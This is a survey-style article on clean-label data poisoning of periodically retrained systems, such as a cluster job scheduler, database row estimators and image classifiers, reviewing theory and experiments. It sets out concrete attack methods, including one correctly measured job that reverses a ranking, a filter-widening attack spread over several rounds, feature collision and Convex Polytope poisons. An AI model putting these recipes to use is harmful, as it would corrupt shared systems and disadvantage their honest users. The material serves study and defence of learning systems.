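# Clean-label data poisoning of retrained decision systems by attackers who cannot see the model

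## How correctly labelled data can corrupt a retrained system

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker gets harmful samples into that data, without needing to break into the software, and the trained model then behaves differently in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, identifies the first known case as a 2006 attack on a program that generated signatures for computer worms.

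In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned sample carries the label that an honest labeller or measurement would give it, so checking the labels does not reveal the attack. Such a check could catch simpler poisoning that uses wrong labels, such as pictures of cats labelled "dog". Clean-label poisoning is a particular concern for learned decision systems, meaning software that ranks, schedules, routes or allocates using a model fitted to past data. Operators often retrain these systems on data generated while the systems run, and outsiders produce much of that data simply by using them.

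### One retraining round

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a university runs a shared computing cluster with a scheduler that queues jobs from many users. To keep the average wait short, the scheduler starts the jobs with the shortest predicted running time first. A model predicts each job's running time using only information available beforehand, such as the program, the size of its input and the number of processors the user requested. The resulting order of jobs is the system's learned prioritisation.

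Every Sunday the operators retrain the model using the week's log, which holds a row of features for each finished job. They label each row with the time the job took, which the scheduler's clock records automatically. A training algorithm then sets the model's parameters so that its predictions are as close as possible, on average, to the measured times. The operators test the new model on jobs they held back from training, and deploy it if it predicts those at least as well as the old one. On Monday the new model starts ordering the queue, and the log begins to fill again.

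Operators retrain models because they go stale. *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* (2020) compared learned models that estimate how many rows a database query will return. When the data changed quickly, the models could not keep up and tended to make large errors, partly because an outdated model kept handling queries until a good replacement was ready. Retraining helps, but it also gives an attacker a chance to corrupt the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors for industrial plants that operators often retrain on operating data because the plant's signals shift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is learning can teach it to ignore the real attack.

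A retraining round can start from scratch with random parameters, or it can start with the previous round's parameters and adjust them to the new data. A common form of updating, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls fine-tuning, keeps the part of a neural network that turns an input into internal features and refits only the final layer. At the extreme, online learners take in one sample at a time and then discard it, as *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes.

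Rounds also differ in how much past data they use. Suppose the cluster finishes 1,000 jobs a week and an attacker submits 50 of them in a single week. If the operators train on the latest week only, the poisoning rate (the poisoned share of the training data) is 5% for one round and then zero. With a four-week window, it is 1.25% for four rounds. If they keep everything, the rate falls to about 0.1% after a year but never reaches zero. A shorter window therefore raises the poisoning rate after a burst but removes the poisoned samples sooner. If the operators update the existing model instead of training a new one, the samples' effect can stay in the parameters after the samples are gone, until later data outweigh it. Deleting the poisoned samples then helps only if the operators also kept an older copy of the model.

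### What the attacker may want

Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as any attack during the training stage. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training samples rather than tampering with the model's parameters directly. Cinà and colleagues sort such attacks by three aims.

Indiscriminate poisoning, also called an availability attack, worsens performance overall, so the cluster's jobs are poorly ordered and everybody waits longer. Targeted poisoning changes the output only for chosen cases, so that one laboratory's jobs always start first, or a rival's always start last. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to respond to a trigger, a pattern known only to the attacker. Any later job that contains the trigger, such as a request for exactly 37 processors, goes to the front of the queue. A backdoor therefore requires the attacker to manipulate inputs both during training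 and when the system is in use.

Indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. A targeted attack barely changes average performance, which is all that Sunday's test measures. The jobs held back for testing also come from the same log as the training jobs, so some of them may be the attacker's own.

In a system that sets priorities, the natural target is often a group of cases, such as every job that runs a certain program, rather than one case or all of them. Vassilev and colleagues call this subpopulation poisoning and report that it needs little knowledge of the model and that the number of poisoned samples required is proportional to the size of the group. The published version for tabular data, the kind a scheduler has, relied on flipping labels, which a user of the cluster cannot do.

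### The attacker's problem in symbols

Cinà and colleagues write most of these attacks as one optimisation problem inside another. Leaving out their symbol for the model's design, the indiscriminate version is

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(V, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p^{\delta}, \theta)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training. The system searches for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the training error on the honest data $D$ combined with the attacker's samples $D_p^{\delta}$, and $\theta^*$ stands for the parameters it finds. In the left-hand part, the attacker picks changes $\delta$ to the samples, from a permitted set $\Delta$, to maximize the error $L$ of the model with parameters $\theta^*$ on a set of clean cases $V$. In the clean-label version, each sample keeps its original label and $\delta$ changes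 only the features.

For a targeted attack the goal changes and the training part stays the same. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, write it as

$$\min_{X_p \in C} \; \mathcal{L}(F(x^t, \theta'), y^{adv})$$

where $X_p$ is the poison, $C$ the set of permissible poisons, $F$ the network, $\theta'$ its parameters after training on poisoned and clean data together, $x^t$ the target case and $y^{adv}$ the output the attacker wants for it. Some attacks add a second term that keeps the error on all other cases low, which is the mathematical form of not attracting attention.

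Crafting poisoned data is difficult because the attacker can change only the data, not the model's parameters. To judge a candidate set of poison, they have to work out what model would result from training on it, so the training problem is nested inside their own. Some simple models allow an exact answer, but neural networks do not. Goldblum and colleagues describe how attackers approximate the answer for neural networks by simulating a few steps of training and tracing the effect back through them. This takes so much memory that an early method crafted its poisoned samples one at a time.

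### Two ways for a label to be correct

"Clean label" has two meanings in this literature, and they do not cover the same samples. Vassilev and colleagues use it for attacks in which the attacker controls the sample but someone or something else supplies the label. In their example from malware research, anybody can submit a file to a shared platform, and antivirus software labels it. Cinà and colleagues and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) use it for attacks that slightly alter a sample's features while its original label remains true.

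Attackers who poison image data usually take a photograph, say of a dog, and change its pixels by amounts too small to notice. A person still sees a dog and labels it "dog". But a small change to the input can produce a large change in a deep network's internal features, and the attacker chooses the change so that the network represents the dog much as it represents a target picture, such as a particular cat. Training then leads the network to label pictures with similar features "dog", including the target picture of the cat.

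Other samples are entirely genuine but unrepresentative, and the system measures their labels itself. Databases are the clearest example. As *CardOOD* (2024) defines it, a row-count estimator learns from pairs of a query and its actual number of rows, which the database can obtain by running the query. In the notation above, the attacker chooses each query $q$ from those the database accepts, but the data in the tables then determines its label $c(q)$. *PACE* (2024) poisons estimators with such queries, keeping them similar to the past workload so that they do not stand out.

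When correct measurements mislead a model, it is often because the features leave something out. Suppose that 90 of the cluster's jobs in a week run the same program on inputs of similar size, and each takes 10 minutes. An attacker submits 10 more that look identical to the scheduler but contain a setting it does not read, which makes each run for 200 minutes. A model that minimises squared error predicts the mean for jobs it cannot tell apart, and the mean is now 29 minutes. The scheduler therefore places honest users' 10-minute jobs behind other people's 20-minute jobs, although every time in the log is correct. The attacker supplied 10% of the rows for this program but only 1% of the week's 1,000 jobs. Unlike an attacker who retouches photographs, they also had to run the jobs, which took about 33 hours of computing.

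The effect depends heavily on the details of the model. *CardOOD* fits row counts on a logarithmic scale to keep relative errors low. If the cluster did the same with running times, its prediction would rise only to about 13.5 minutes, and honest users' jobs would stay ahead of the 20-minute ones.

When the features fully determine the label, as a query and the current tables determine a row count, the attacker cannot create contradictory examples but can still change the mix of training data. A model of limited flexibility cannot be accurate everywhere, and training it to minimise average error favours accuracy where samples are dense. A flood of unusual queries therefore makes the model more accurate on those queries and less accurate on the ones that ordinary users send. A very flexible model with plenty of honest data would probably lose little accuracy.

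The two kinds of clean-label poison exploit different weaknesses, so success with one is weak evidence about the other. This matters because most of the poisoning research that Cinà and colleagues reviewed concerns image classifiers, where attackers usually alter samples slightly, while the poison that reaches a scheduler or a database consists mostly of genuine samples.

### What an outsider knows and can do

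In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the parameters or design of the target model, the one they want to affect, but usage otherwise varies. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for attackers with little or no knowledge, who may still send the system queries and see its answers. Cinà and colleagues also apply it to attackers who know part of the training data or something about the model, a case Vassilev and colleagues would call grey-box. Two "black-box" success rates may therefore be based on quite different assumptions about what the attacker knows.

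On the cluster, an outsider knows that short jobs go first. They can guess most of the features because they fill in the submission form. They see how long their own jobs wait, and they can submit more jobs up to a quota, which caps the poisoning rate. They cannot see other users' jobs, the training algorithm or the length of the window, and they cannot write labels.

Attackers who cannot see the model cannot solve the two-level problem, because they have neither $D$ nor a way to compute $\theta^*$. They can instead gather data that resemble the target's, train a surrogate model on them, work out which samples would damage the surrogate after retraining, and submit those samples to the real system. How well the samples also work on the real system is called their transferability, and it depends on how similar the two models are. Attackers can also query the real system and use its answers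 to refine the attack, but Cinà and colleagues found that most black-box poisoning to date had relied on surrogates.

Fooling a fixed model is much easier than poisoning a future one. An attacker with query access to a fixed model can submit an input, look at the answer, adjust the input and try again as often as the system allows. A poisoner has to influence a model that will be trained later, partly on other people's data, and perhaps after a cleaning step that discards some of the poison. On the cluster, the poisoner can check for success only once a week, by looking for slight changes in waiting times.

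Goldblum and colleagues report that in experiments, feature collision, the technique behind the dog and the cat above, was unreliable when the attacker did not know the target's architecture and training settings. Cinà and colleagues explain that a different network, or the same one retrained from scratch, may represent the poisoned sample differently, so that it no longer lies near its target. To reduce this risk, attackers craft poison against several surrogate models at once. Even so, Cinà and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the performance of targeted attacks in black-box settings needed further investigation.

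### Natural drift, induced drift and tricks at the time of use

Conditions also change without an attacker. The university buys faster processors, or a new department arrives with a program that nobody used before. This change in real conditions is called natural drift, and the purpose of retraining is to make the model follow it. Poisoned data cause induced drift, which is a movement of the model away from real conditions.

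Korycki and Krawczyk explain why software has trouble distinguishing real changes in data from faked ones. Many systems use a drift detector, a program that monitors the model's errors or the statistics of incoming data and signals that a new model is needed when recent samples differ enough from older ones. Such detectors measure how much the data have changed without examining what the new samples contain. An attacker can exploit this by faking a change when the data are stable, so that the system adapts to something false. They can also supply samples that contradict a real change, so that the system adapts late or not at all.

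Korycki and Krawczyk suggest distinguishing real drift from attacks by how each appears over time. Real drift becomes steadily more common in the data, while attacks may come periodically and make up a small part of it. This assumes something about how attackers behave, and a patient attacker could defeat it by raising the share of unusual jobs a little each week, which would look just like a new pattern gradually replacing an old one. However, Korycki and Krawczyk expect that faking a whole coherent pattern takes considerable knowledge of the real data, and a black-box attacker has little of that knowledge.

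Poisoned samples with flipped labels or modified features are hard to detect, and genuine samples used as poison are harder still. A long job from a new department and a long job from an attacker can produce identical rows in the log, with the same correct label, so inspecting the row can't tell them apart. They differ in who sent the job and in whether honest users will keep sending jobs like it.

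Poisoning also differs from evasion, in which the attacker manipulates an input at the time of use and leaves the model unchanged. A user who jumps the queue by disguising a ten-hour job as a short one has evaded this week's model. The term "adversarial drift" can be confusing because *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) uses it for changes in incoming data that occur when attackers alter their inputs to get past a deployed classifier, which is evasion rather than poisoning.

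In a retrained system, though, evasion also affects later models. On Sunday the disguised job enters the training data with its true time of ten hours. The next model will then predict longer times for jobs that look like it, including genuinely short ones. The user only wanted to jump the queue, but other people's jobs now wait longer, as they would if someone had poisoned the data on purpose.

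## What theory says about transfer and the amount of poison needed

An outsider who wants to poison a retrained system needs samples that harm the operator's model as well as the surrogate model used to choose them, and needs enough of them to outweigh the honest data. Researchers have analysed both requirements mathematically, mostly for models much simpler than neural networks.

### Why poison chosen on a surrogate can work on the target

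Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied an attacker who knows which features the target model uses but cannot query it. Guided by a surrogate, the attacker moves the features of a poisoned sample by an amount $\delta$ of length at most $\rho$. As before, $L$ is the retrained model's error on clean cases. For a small move, the error changes by about

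$$\Delta L \approx \delta^\top \nabla_x L$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one number for each feature of the poisoned sample. Each number is the rate at which the error rises as that feature increases. This rate includes the feature's effect on training, which is the inner problem of the two-level formulation.

An attacker who could see the target would move the sample along this gradient, because the error rises fastest in that direction. The outsider can compute only the surrogate's gradient, $\nabla_x \hat{L}$, and moves along that instead. Putting this move into the approximation gives

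$$\Delta L \approx \rho \, S \, R, \qquad S = \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla_x \hat{L}^\top \, \nabla_x L}{\lVert \nabla_x \hat{L} \rVert_2 \, \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2}$$

$S$ is the size of the target's input gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to poison, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the target's gradient and the surrogate's. If $R$ is 1, an attacker using the surrogate does as much damage as one with full knowledge of the target. If $R$ is 0.3, the attacker does about 30% as much, and if it is negative, the poison improves the target.

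Another measure, the variability of the surrogate's loss, does not appear in this formula. Demontis and colleagues define it as the variance of the loss $\hat{\ell}$ that the attacker is trying to raise, across surrogates trained on different samples $D$ from the same source:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_D[\hat{\ell}^{\,2}] - \mathbb{E}_D[\hat{\ell}\,]^2$$

If $V$ is large, the poison that works best on one surrogate may do so because of chance features of that surrogate's training data, and would then probably fail on the target.

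Demontis and colleagues tested these measures on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They used 500 clean training images and up to 125 poisoned ones, 20% of the total. The surrogates were standard classifiers such as logistic regression and support vector machines, each in a simple and a complex version. They controlled complexity with regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that keeps a model simple. Simple targets had smaller input gradients than complex targets of the same type, and the poison harmed them less.

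Alignment mattered more than variability for poisoning. When alignment was higher, the surrogate's poison tended to resemble an insider's poison more closely and to do a larger share of the damage that the insider's poison did. Variability mattered less because the error that a poisoner tries to raise is fairly stable for most classifiers. When the surrogates were support vector machines, higher variability even correlated with better transfer.

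This changes which surrogate works best. Simple surrogates transferred best on average for evasion, whereas the best surrogates for poisoning were generally about as complex as the target. However, simple logistic and ridge surrogates did better against linear targets. Poison made with a surrogate sometimes did more harm than poison made by attacking the target directly, because the surrogate's smoother loss made good poison easier to find. In a smaller experiment with face photographs, Demontis and colleagues found no significant difference between simple and complex surrogates and attributed this to the small training sets.

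An outsider cannot measure $R$ because it contains the target's gradient, so the formula is better for explaining an attack's success or failure afterwards than for predicting it. The formula is also an approximation for small moves, and it may not capture all the effects of a sample far from all the others.

### A ranking reversed by correct measurements

Suppose a scheduler runs the cheapest jobs first and predicts each job's cost from a single feature $x$. The true cost is $(x-2)^2$. The log holds 99 ordinary jobs, 33 each at $x = 2$, $3$ and $4$, with costs of 0, 1 and 4. The model is a straight line fitted by least squares, which means that it minimises the sum of squared errors. Its slope is

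$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum (x - \bar{x})(c - \bar{c})}{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2} = \frac{132}{66} = 2$$

where $c$ is a job's cost and the bars denote averages. The line predicts costs of about −0.3, 1.7 and 3.7. A negative cost is absurd, but the order is right, and the scheduler uses only the order.

An attacker submits one job at $x = -8$, and the system correctly records its cost as 100. The old line would have predicted −20, an error of about 120. Once squared, this error is far larger than all the others combined, so the fit tilts to reduce it, and the slope becomes $-938.85/185.79$, or about −5. The scheduler then runs the highest-cost ordinary jobs first, although every cost in the log is correct and only one job in 100 is poisoned. A test on ordinary jobs that the attacker cannot influence would reveal the problem, because their average squared error rises from about 0.2 to 34.

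Limiting $x$ makes the attack much harder. If the system accepts only jobs with $x$ between 0 and 4, the most useful correct point for the attacker is $x = 0$, where the cost is 4. The slope is still just above zero after 23 such jobs and turns negative with the 24th, when the attacker has supplied 24 of 123 jobs, or 19.5% of the data.

The limit protects less if the attacker can move it. Suppose the filter starts with the range of the ordinary jobs, 2 to 4, and accepts anything up to 1 beyond the range of the data accepted so far. The operators keep all accepted jobs and refit the filter and the line each round. The attacker submits one job per round, always at the lowest value the filter will then accept.

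| Round | Poisoned job's $x$ | Its correct cost | Slope after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.61 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 1.04 |
| 4 | −2 | 16 | 0.24 |
| 5 | −3 | 25 | −0.69 |

The order reverses in round five, with 5 poisoned jobs among 104. The job at $x = 1$ barely affects the line, and adding more copies of it would never reverse the order. The attacker uses it to widen the filter for the next job.

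The table assumes that the 99 ordinary jobs stay the same throughout. If 99 new ones arrive each round and the operators keep them all, the reversal comes in round eight instead, with 8 poisoned jobs among 800. It still happens because each new poisoned job lies further out than the last, so its pull grows faster than the amount of honest data.

### Why the model's misfit matters

None of these attacks would harm a model that could fit a parabola. The true cost is $x^2 - 4x + 4$, and the ordinary jobs have three different values of $x$, which is enough to determine that curve exactly. Any correctly labeled point the attacker adds also lies on the curve, so retraining leaves the model unchanged. In the terms of Demontis and colleagues, the target's gradient $S$ is zero for every move that keeps the label correct, so no surrogate can help the attacker.

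In this example, correct labels do harm only because the model cannot represent the truth. A flood of unusual queries exploits the same weakness in an inflexible row-count estimator. "Clean" describes the poison's labels, but whether the poison is harmless also depends on the model.

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. It assumes that the true rule is among those the model can represent, and that training returns a rule with no errors on the training data. Correctly labelled poison then cannot raise the overall error much, because the trained rule must still agree with all $m$ honest samples. Any rule that does so has an error of at most about $d/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is.

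The attacker may still be able to cause mistakes on chosen inputs. Blum and colleagues illustrate this with rules that answer "yes" inside one interval between 0 and 1 and "no" elsewhere. Suppose the right answer is always "no", and the training algorithm picks the longest "yes" interval that contradicts no sample. The attacker adds correctly labelled "no" samples everywhere except around a chosen point. The gap around that point becomes the longest, so the model wrongly answers "yes" there. An algorithm that picks the shortest consistent interval resists this attack with the same data and the same class of rules.

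For linear classifiers with two or more features, Blum and colleagues show that no training algorithm can guarantee a small share of attackable cases if honest samples may lie arbitrarily close to the boundary and the attacker can add unlimited poison. If the attacker can add at most $t$ samples, keeping the attackable share below $\alpha$ takes roughly $dt/\alpha$ honest samples, where $d$ is the VC dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $m$ honest samples, the attackable share therefore stays below $\alpha$ for up to about $\alpha m/d$ poisoned ones. For 100,000 honest samples, a VC dimension of 10 and a permitted attackable share of 1%, that is about 100 poisoned samples, or 0.1% of the data.

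These results seem to conflict with the finding of Demontis and colleagues that simpler models resist poison better. The likely reason is that their attack changed each poisoned digit's pixels but kept its label, without requiring the label to remain correct. A simple model can partly ignore a sample that contradicts the rest, whereas a flexible one may change to fit it. When the label is correct and the features determine it, a flexible model can fit the sample without losing accuracy elsewhere. The tests by Demontis and colleagues partly support this explanation. Random forests and neural networks were fairly robust, perhaps because they had enough capacity to fit the odd samples without affecting the rest.

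Real measurements are also noisy. The same job on the same cluster takes longer on some days than on others, so no function of the features always gives exactly the right label. Blum and colleagues left such cases out because it is unclear what a clean label would be. In *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, Heinzler (2025) takes a first step by proving guarantees for a learner that may decline to answer, even when a random share of the labels is wrong. The proof covers only rules that compare a single number with a threshold, so it does not cover a scheduler that uses dozens of features.

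### How much poison a particular harmful model requires

One job was enough to reverse the ranking because least squares does not limit the influence of a distant point. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) ask more generally which harmful models an attacker can produce and how much poison each requires. They measure poison by the ratio $\epsilon$ of poisoned to clean samples, so $\epsilon = 1$ means half of the final data is poisoned.

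Training comes to rest at parameters where the average gradient of the training error is zero, since no small change then reduces the error. Suppose the attacker wants the system to end up with harmful parameters $w$. At $w$, the honest data have an average gradient $g(\mu)$ that pushes training away, and the poison has to cancel that push with its own average gradient $g(\nu)$:

$$g(\mu) + \epsilon \, g(\nu) = 0$$

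Whether this is feasible depends on how strongly a single sample can influence training. In least-squares regression, a sample's influence grows without limit as it moves away from the rest of the data. Lu and colleagues show that in this setting an attacker who can freely choose features and labels can reach any parameters at any poisoning rate above zero. Requiring correct labels restricts which models the attacker can produce but does not necessarily limit the damage. In the ranking example, moving the single poisoned job from −8 to −100 changes the slope from about −5 to about −100.

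Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, behaves differently. To hold the model at harmful parameters, the poison has to push them outwards, and one sample can contribute at most about 0.28 to that push. Confident correct predictions push less and less, and wrong ones push the other way. This gives a threshold:

$$\epsilon \ge \tau = \max\left\{ \frac{\langle w, g(\mu) \rangle}{0.28},\; 0 \right\}$$

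where $\langle w, g(\mu) \rangle$ measures how strongly the honest data resist the harmful parameters. If it is 0.14, the threshold is 0.5, or one poisoned sample for every two honest ones. Below the threshold, no poison of any kind can produce exactly those parameters, so the limit holds for clean-label attackers too. In a small test with two features, Lu and colleagues reduced accuracy from 100% to zero once the ratio reached the threshold, and not before.

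However, an attacker rarely needs one exact set of parameters. Lu and colleagues chose parameters that would lower the accuracy of ResNet-18, a neural network that classifies small photographs, by 21.7 percentage points. They estimated a threshold of 1.29 for reaching those parameters, which means that more than half of the final data would have to be poisoned. Yet an attack aimed at the same parameters lowered accuracy by 13.7 points with a ratio of poisoned to clean data of only 0.03. An attack below the threshold therefore cannot produce the exact parameters it aims at, but it may still do harm.

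Limiting the features helped here, as it did in the ranking example. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, an attack with a ratio of 0.03 lowered accuracy by 22.8 points when the poisoned samples could lie anywhere, but by 11.3 points when Lu and colleagues confined them to the range of the clean data. In all these attacks, the attacker knew the model's design and had the clean training data, so an outsider would probably do less damage.

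### Which data resist poisoning

The clean data also affect how much damage an attacker can do. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran the best known indiscriminate attacks on linear classifiers for several datasets, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The attacks did about equal damage on any one dataset, but the damage differed greatly between datasets.

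| Data | Error before (%) | Error added (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (emails) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

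The last two columns describe the data along the direction that the clean classifier uses to tell the classes apart. Separation is the distance between the two class averages, and spread is the standard deviation within the classes. The permitted range is the greatest possible distance between two acceptable poisoned samples. Poisoning did the least damage to datasets with well-separated, compact classes and a narrow permitted range.

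Error before the attack is a poor predictor of vulnerability. Adult had by far the highest initial error, but the attack raised it only a little. Removing the emails nearest the boundary from Enron cut its initial error to 0.2% but left it just as vulnerable. Adult fits the pattern in the table only when the measures are computed from cases that the clean classifier gets right. Suya and colleagues stress that they have not yet shown that the correlation is causal.

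They do prove an upper limit on the damage:

$$\text{error after poisoning} \;\le\; L(h_c) + \epsilon \, \ell(\text{Size})$$

$L(h_c)$ is the loss of the clean classifier $h_c$ on honest data, $\epsilon$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean samples, and $\ell(\text{Size})$ is a bound on the loss from one poisoned sample, given the permitted range. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on honest and poisoned data together. Since it could always pick the clean classifier, the chosen classifier's total loss cannot exceed the clean classifier's total loss on the same mixture. The chosen classifier's error on honest cases is no larger than its total loss.

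With the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, $\ell(\text{Size})$ is one plus the permitted range. If the clean loss is 0.05 and the ratio is 3%, a range of 4 limits the error to 20%. A range of 40 puts the limit above 100%, so it no longer constrains the error.

This limit covers clean-label attackers, since the attackers in the proof can do everything they can. The measured damage is less relevant to them, because Suya and colleagues let the attacker attach either label to any permitted point. In the simplest case they solved exactly, with one feature and two bell-shaped classes, the best poison lies at the far ends of the permitted range and has the opposite label to nearby honest samples. An attacker who can only submit jobs to a scheduler could not produce this poison.

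The proof also assumes that the permitted range is fixed in advance. If operators refit a filter on the data it has let through, the range changes, so a limit calculated in the first round may not hold in the fifth. Even in the first round, a filter may not make the range narrow. When Suya and colleagues filtered the Enron data, the ratio in the last column rose from 0.01 to 0.11, but the attack still raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filter.

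### How far the limits carry over to neural networks

A neural network learns its own features, so retraining can change them along with the final classification layer. Lu and colleagues show that their threshold is still necessary for such networks but no longer sufficient. For networks with ten classes, they used the two-class formula because it predicted the results better than the limit they prove for ten classes, which is about a quarter as large. Suya and colleagues have only preliminary results for networks, in which their measures tracked vulnerability across datasets when the models were similar.

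The threshold is much lower when the attacker wants a single mistake. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues calculated it for ResNet-18 parameters that misclassify one chosen photograph and differ little from the clean ones. The average thresholds ranged from about 0.04% to 0.34%, below the 1% of poisoned data that their clean-label attacks used. The threshold for indiscriminate damage of the size that Lu and colleagues aimed for is roughly 100 times higher or more, even on the stricter ten-class formula.

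The threshold is a rough guide to difficulty. For each of ten kinds of object, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest wrong label to induce with the hardest. The threshold was lower for the easier label in eight cases and higher in the other two, dogs and horses. It also varied widely between individual photographs.

Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which Suya and colleagues discuss, the number of poisoned samples that a dataset of $N$ samples can tolerate in a targeted attack is proportional to $N/n$ for any learning algorithm. Here $n$ is the number of clean samples that the most efficient learner needs to get the chosen case right. With $N = 50{,}000$ and $n = 500$, the tolerable number is on the order of 100. Cases that are harder to learn would therefore be easier to poison. In practice, $n$ is usually unknown.

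None of these limits on quantity accounts for how much effect an attacker who cannot see the model loses by using a surrogate. Cinà and colleagues write that attacks computed on a surrogate transfer with high probability under some mild conditions. Xu and colleagues cite benchmark results in which targeted attacks on neural networks lost much of their effect when computed on a surrogate, so they gave their own attackers full knowledge of the model. The formula of Demontis and colleagues allows for both outcomes because the damage is proportional to an alignment that can be high for one pair of models and close to zero for another.

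## Experiments on image classifiers

In theory, poisoning well under 1% of the training data may be enough to cause one chosen mistake. Experiments test whether an attacker can find such poison and whether it still works on a network they have never seen. Most of these experiments use small photographs, usually from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and dogs. The attacker chooses a target photograph and a wrong label for it, then slightly alters some training photographs, usually ones for which that label is correct. The attack succeeds if the retrained network gives the target photograph the chosen label.

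Results depend heavily on how much of the network the operator retrains. Last-layer fine-tuning refits only the final layer of an existing network, while full fine-tuning adjusts every layer. Training from scratch starts with no existing features for an attacker to exploit. Several research teams call full fine-tuning "end-to-end training", which makes it easy to mistake for training from scratch.

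### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced feature collision, the technique in the earlier example of the dog and the cat. Starting from an ordinary photograph $b$ of the wrong class, the attacker looks for a poisoned version $p$ that solves

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

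where $t$ is the target photograph and $f$ gives the network's internal features. The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of $b$.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a network that classified photographs as dogs or fish, with only its final layer retrained. They ran it 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poisoned photograph, and it always succeeded. Accuracy on other photographs fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. However, the conditions were very favourable to the attacker, who knew the network's parameters. The final layer also had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training photographs, so it could fit every photograph exactly, including the poisoned one.

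With full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, an attack using a single poisoned photograph failed. The network adjusted its early layers until the poison's features lay among those of its own class again, while the target's features stayed where they were. To prevent this separation, Shafahi and colleagues blended the target, at up to 30% opacity, into many different poisoned photographs. With 50 of them, the attack made the network label a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The attack worked more often on targets that were unusual for their class. Its success rate was 70% for the 50 airplanes that the network classified least confidently, compared with 53% for airplanes chosen at random.

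### Surrounding the target

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Convex Polytope, an attack designed to transfer better to unseen networks. It replaces the collision with a looser requirement, that several poisons together surround the target. A linear final layer gives a label to every point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities. These points form a convex region, which means that any weighted average of points in the region is also in it. So if the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, any linear final layer that labels all the poisons "ship" must also label the target "ship".

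The attacker looks for $k$ poisons $x_1, \dots, x_k$ that come as close as possible to this in $m$ surrogate networks at once:

$$\min_{x, c} \; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\lVert f_i(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij} f_i(x_j) \rVert^2}{\lVert f_i(t) \rVert^2}$$

The weights $c_{ij}$ cannot be negative and must add up to 1 in each network, but may differ between networks. Each poison must also stay within a small distance of its original photograph.

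Zhu and colleagues used 18 surrogates, three versions of each of six network designs. They also left dropout on while crafting the poison. Dropout randomly disables some of a network's units at each step, so the attacker in effect crafts against many slightly different networks without storing them all.

The claim of over 50% success with 1% poisoning comes from experiments that fine-tuned only a network's last layer on 500 photographs. Five of these, all ships, were poisoned, and the target was a frog. The network that supplied the features and the surrogates had already been trained on the same 48,000 clean CIFAR-10 photographs. Zhu and colleagues also chose training settings that made the last layer overfit the 500 photographs. Convex Polytope succeeded about half the time or more against most of the eight networks tested, two of which had designs absent from the surrogates. Feature collision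 never exceeded 50% success.

Surrounding the target in the last layer's features almost never worked when the whole network was fine-tuned. Zhu and colleagues therefore applied the same objective to the features at several depths. The success rate then exceeded 60% on networks that shared a design with a surrogate, but remained low on GoogLeNet, whose design differed more.

Convex Polytope can leave the target so close to the edge of the region surrounded by the poisons that a small difference between networks puts it outside. Suppose a surrogate represents the target as 5 and two poisons as 4.9 and 9. The target is between the poisons, so the objective is already zero and the attacker has no reason to adjust them. But if the operator's network represents the first poison as 5.1, the target is no longer between them. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixed every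 weight at $1/k$, so the average of the poisons' features has to match the target's. Poisons at 4 and 6 meet this condition, and the target stays between them even if one moves by 0.2.

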